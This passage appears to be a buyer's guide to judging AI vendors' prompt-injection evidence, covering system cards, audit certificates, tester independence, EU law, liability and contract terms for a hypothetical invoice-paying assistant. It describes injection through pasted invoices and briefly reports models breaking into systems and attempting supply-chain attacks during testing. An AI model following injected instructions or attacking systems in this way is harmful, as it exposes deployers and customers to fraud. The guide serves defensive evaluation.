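In July, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows how quickly such a result becomes a headline. Even if all 129 scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. By September, Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker was succeeding in 91% of its attempts against Opus 5 running without probes. The two results come from different tasks and don't contradict each other, but the headline alone would have badly misled a buyer about coding agents.

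A model's results on the same benchmark can change between editions. The Decoder gives the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 tries in Gray Swan's test as 2.0%, while Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. A buyer comparing two models should therefore take both figures from the same edition of the test.

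Launch pages are weaker evidence than system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model supports this for every injection evaluation it reports, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters looked for a figure for the size of this decline and found none (*Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection*, 2026).

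The exception matters a great deal to whoever builds the payments assistant. Digital Matters explains that text arriving through a tool carries a marker of where it came from, whereas pasted text sits in the same message as the user's request. If the engineers copied each invoice into the prompt because that is easier than building a tool to fetch it, they would be putting the criminal's words where this model is weaker. A company that picked the model for its injection results could lose the benefit through this one design choice.

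OpenAI's documents need the same care. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra omitted unfavourable outside findings that the system card included. Socket sells security software and may benefit from such criticism, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the two documents. Six days after release, OpenAI added a statement to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Buyers should save a dated copy of any card they rely on and check its change log before renewing a contract.

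Suppliers report attack test results in different ways. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, and covered only known attacks on connectors (links to other services). Anthropic gives attack success rates, where lower is better, for several kinds of work. Before comparing two suppliers, a buyer should convert both results into the number of successful attacks and the number of attempts, and leave a blank where a supplier ran no comparable test.

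### What the certificates certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the product. A certified supplier could therefore sell an assistant that follows hidden instructions. The certificate is still useful evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for handling such a fault once a customer reports it.

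SOC 2 is an audit report, although salespeople often call it a certificate. An accountant assesses the supplier's controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The list of controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, deserves a buyer's attention. So does the list of outside companies whose controls the audit left out, which may include the developer of the underlying model.

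AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, created it in 2025. Certification combines an audit of controls with attacks on the agent, which testers repeat while the certificate is valid. This makes it the most relevant of the three for a buyer of agents. But the testers attack the supplier's configuration, without the mailbox, contracts and bank connection that the payments company will add. The buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate, including the attacks that worked.

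None of these documents could replace the 300 attack emails or the inspection of the bank interface in the payments company's safety case. A SOC 2 report could support a narrower claim, for example that the supplier's staff can't freely read the company's invoices.

### Who did the testing, and on whose terms

The supplier usually chooses and pays the tester, so a tester who wants more business has a reason to be lenient, though the result may still be accurate. Some outside evaluators are also restricted in what they can see and publish, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic. A buyer should ask who chose and paid the tester and what restrictions applied, even when the tester is well known.

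Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 itself. It now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so their results are closer to what customers will experience, but the testers learn less about the underlying model. The card omits two observations by outside partners because Anthropic needed a third party's approval to describe them. Readers know about them only because Anthropic had an older model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft and then published the review. Anthropic considers both milder than an incident it did describe, but outsiders can't check this.

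Preparing records for outside reviewers can improve a supplier's evidence before the reviewers read any of it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A supplier that has never had to share its records with outsiders has had less reason to search this thoroughly.

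Buyers also need a way to judge the testers. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a series of reports that Partnership on AI began publishing in 2026, asks how assurance providers can demonstrate competence, independence and legitimacy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, wants the field to develop professional associations that vet applicants, publish lists of members, investigate complaints and expel members who break the rules. It also suggests that members' contracts let an association see client information when overseeing their work. This last proposal matters most because nobody can investigate a careless test if the evidence belongs to the supplier.

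A UK government roadmap of September 2025 proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurers, along with guidance on what information they need from the companies they assess. Much of this is still only planned. ISO/IEC 42006, published the same year, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not cover red-teaming. There is no official register of competent AI red teams, so a buyer should ask for a sample report and for the names and experience of the people who will do the work.

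Weak demand is part of the problem. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) draws on one of the Partnership's reports to argue that too few organisations seek outside assurance. He works for Armilla, which assesses and insures AI systems and would gain from more demand, but he is probably right. A supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough test if its customers buy without one.

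Partnership on AI also works with Resaro, the testing firm behind the Singapore Airlines exercise. In May they presented a joint framework in Singapore, intended for repeated assessments rather than a single certification. According to *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, the framework's case studies identified specific improvements that systems needed before use, which suppliers' benchmarks had not done. Resaro sells such assessments, so the comparison is not neutral, but it is consistent with Singapore's pilot, where testers mostly had to build their own data for each use.

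Buyers may increasingly have to ask for evidence in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* compares 13 organisations and finds that model providers are sharing more information privately, while public disclosure remains uneven. A buyer can reasonably sign a confidentiality agreement to get the full test report, as long as it may show the report to its auditor and insurer.

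### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act applies to suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU and to deployers based there. It can also cover companies elsewhere, including British ones, if people use their system's output in the EU. Its duties begin on different dates. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the last two dates in this table, originally August 2026 and August 2027.

| Date | Duties that begin |
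|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, including documentation for businesses that build on them |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI, and EU powers to fine suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
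| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts |

For high-risk uses, suppliers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, and document the system. Deployers will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

Paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the payments company would have few duties under the Act. It could have more if it used the assistant to judge whether individual customers deserve credit. It would then have changed the system's purpose, so it would take on the supplier's duties as well as the deployer's. A company that builds its own assistant on somebody else's model may also count as the supplier of that assistant.

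The strictest rules for general-purpose models concern the largest risks. Anthropic has one compliance framework that covers both the EU's code of practice on such models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Compliance with either is welcome, but neither requires a supplier to show that its model can safely pay invoices.

### What a test record does for liability

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, the chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy, which another page of its website explained, did not allow applications after travel.

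Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The ruling was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is still a sensible guide for deployers, because few judges are likely to accept that a company can publish information through a chatbot and then disown it.

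Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A test record might have helped, since a company accused of carelessness can use one to show what it checked and repaired, but a record can also hurt the company. If the payments company's testers had reported the bank-details attack in March and the company had launched in April without fixing it, a claimant's lawyer would cite that report first. The remedy is to fix serious findings or have a named person explain in writing why the company accepted them. Avoiding tests so that no bad results exist would be worse for customers and hard to defend as reasonable care.

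Having taken care is a weaker defence under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Clean test results are therefore no defence by themselves. They still matter, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, including test records, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive protects individuals against harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the payments company could not use it to recover stolen money and would have to rely mainly on its contract.

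### Questions and contract terms

A good answer in a sales meeting gives little assurance if the supplier can change the product the following week, so each question should lead to a contract term.

| Question | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which exact version did you test, and can another model answer in its place? | A named version, 30 days' notice of changes, access to the old version meanwhile, and logs that record which model answered |
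| Which safeguards were on, and will they run on our account? | A list of safeguards, with notice before the supplier removes or weakens one |
| How many tries and successes were there, for each attack goal and each kind of tool? | The full test report, which the buyer may share with its auditor and insurer |
| Who chose and paid the testers, what could they see, and who could edit their report? | A signed statement of scope from the testers |
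| Which serious findings remain open? | A list at signing, and notice of new ones within three working days |
| May we attack the product ourselves? | Written permission, with an agreed sending rate and a contact for emergencies |
| What happens after a loss? | Logs kept for a year, help with the investigation, and a liability cap that matches the possible loss |

Suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the invented assistant costs £500 a month, the cap would be £6,000. That would cover six thefts of £900 but not twenty, which would total £18,000. The company could negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or lower the payment limits.

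Large model developers rarely rewrite their terms for a small customer. Such a customer should focus on the controls it owns, such as a cap in the bank interface, which works regardless of what the supplier's contract allows.

### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

Suppose that three invented suppliers offer the payments company similar assistants.

| Evidence and terms | Decision |
|---|---|
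| Supplier A names the model version, provides raw counts and permits testing. The company's own red team gets no money out, and the bank interface enforces the approved-payee list and the payment cap. | Accept. The assistant may pay invoices under £1,000 without a clerk. |
| Supplier B provides a system card and a SOC 2 report. It won't share its red-team results, and it updates the model without notice. | Accept with limits. The assistant drafts payments but has no power to send them, and a clerk checks each one against the invoice. |
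| Supplier C has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its product needs permission to edit supplier records and pay any account, and its terms forbid testing. | Refuse, unless the supplier removes those permissions and allows a test. |

The company would have no way to find out whether Supplier C's model is the best of the three, and one hidden instruction could cost the company more than the assistant saves. Supplier B's evidence on fraud is no better than C's, but its product can work without the power to pay, so the company can make up for the missing evidence by withholding that power.

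The buyer's effort in checking the evidence should match the harm the product could do. If the product only suggests wording for emails that staff will read before sending, the buyer can check how the supplier handles data and skip most of the questions above. If the product can move money, the buyer needs answers about the version, safeguards and permissions, and also needs to run its own test. If the product helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the buyer should also pay for legal advice and an outside review.

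A hypothetical building firm has five staff and handles 40 invoices a month. It can't hire a red team, and no supplier will negotiate with it. In an afternoon, the owner could read the prompt-injection pages of the system card and the list of customer controls in the SOC 2 report. The owner could then ask the bank to set a low daily limit and allow automatic payments only to approved accounts, and could email the assistant ten fake invoices in a trial account that can't move money. Even if none of the ten triggered a payment, the true success rate of such fakes could be as high as 26%, so the firm should use the bank's limits, rather than the test result, to decide how much the assistant may pay.
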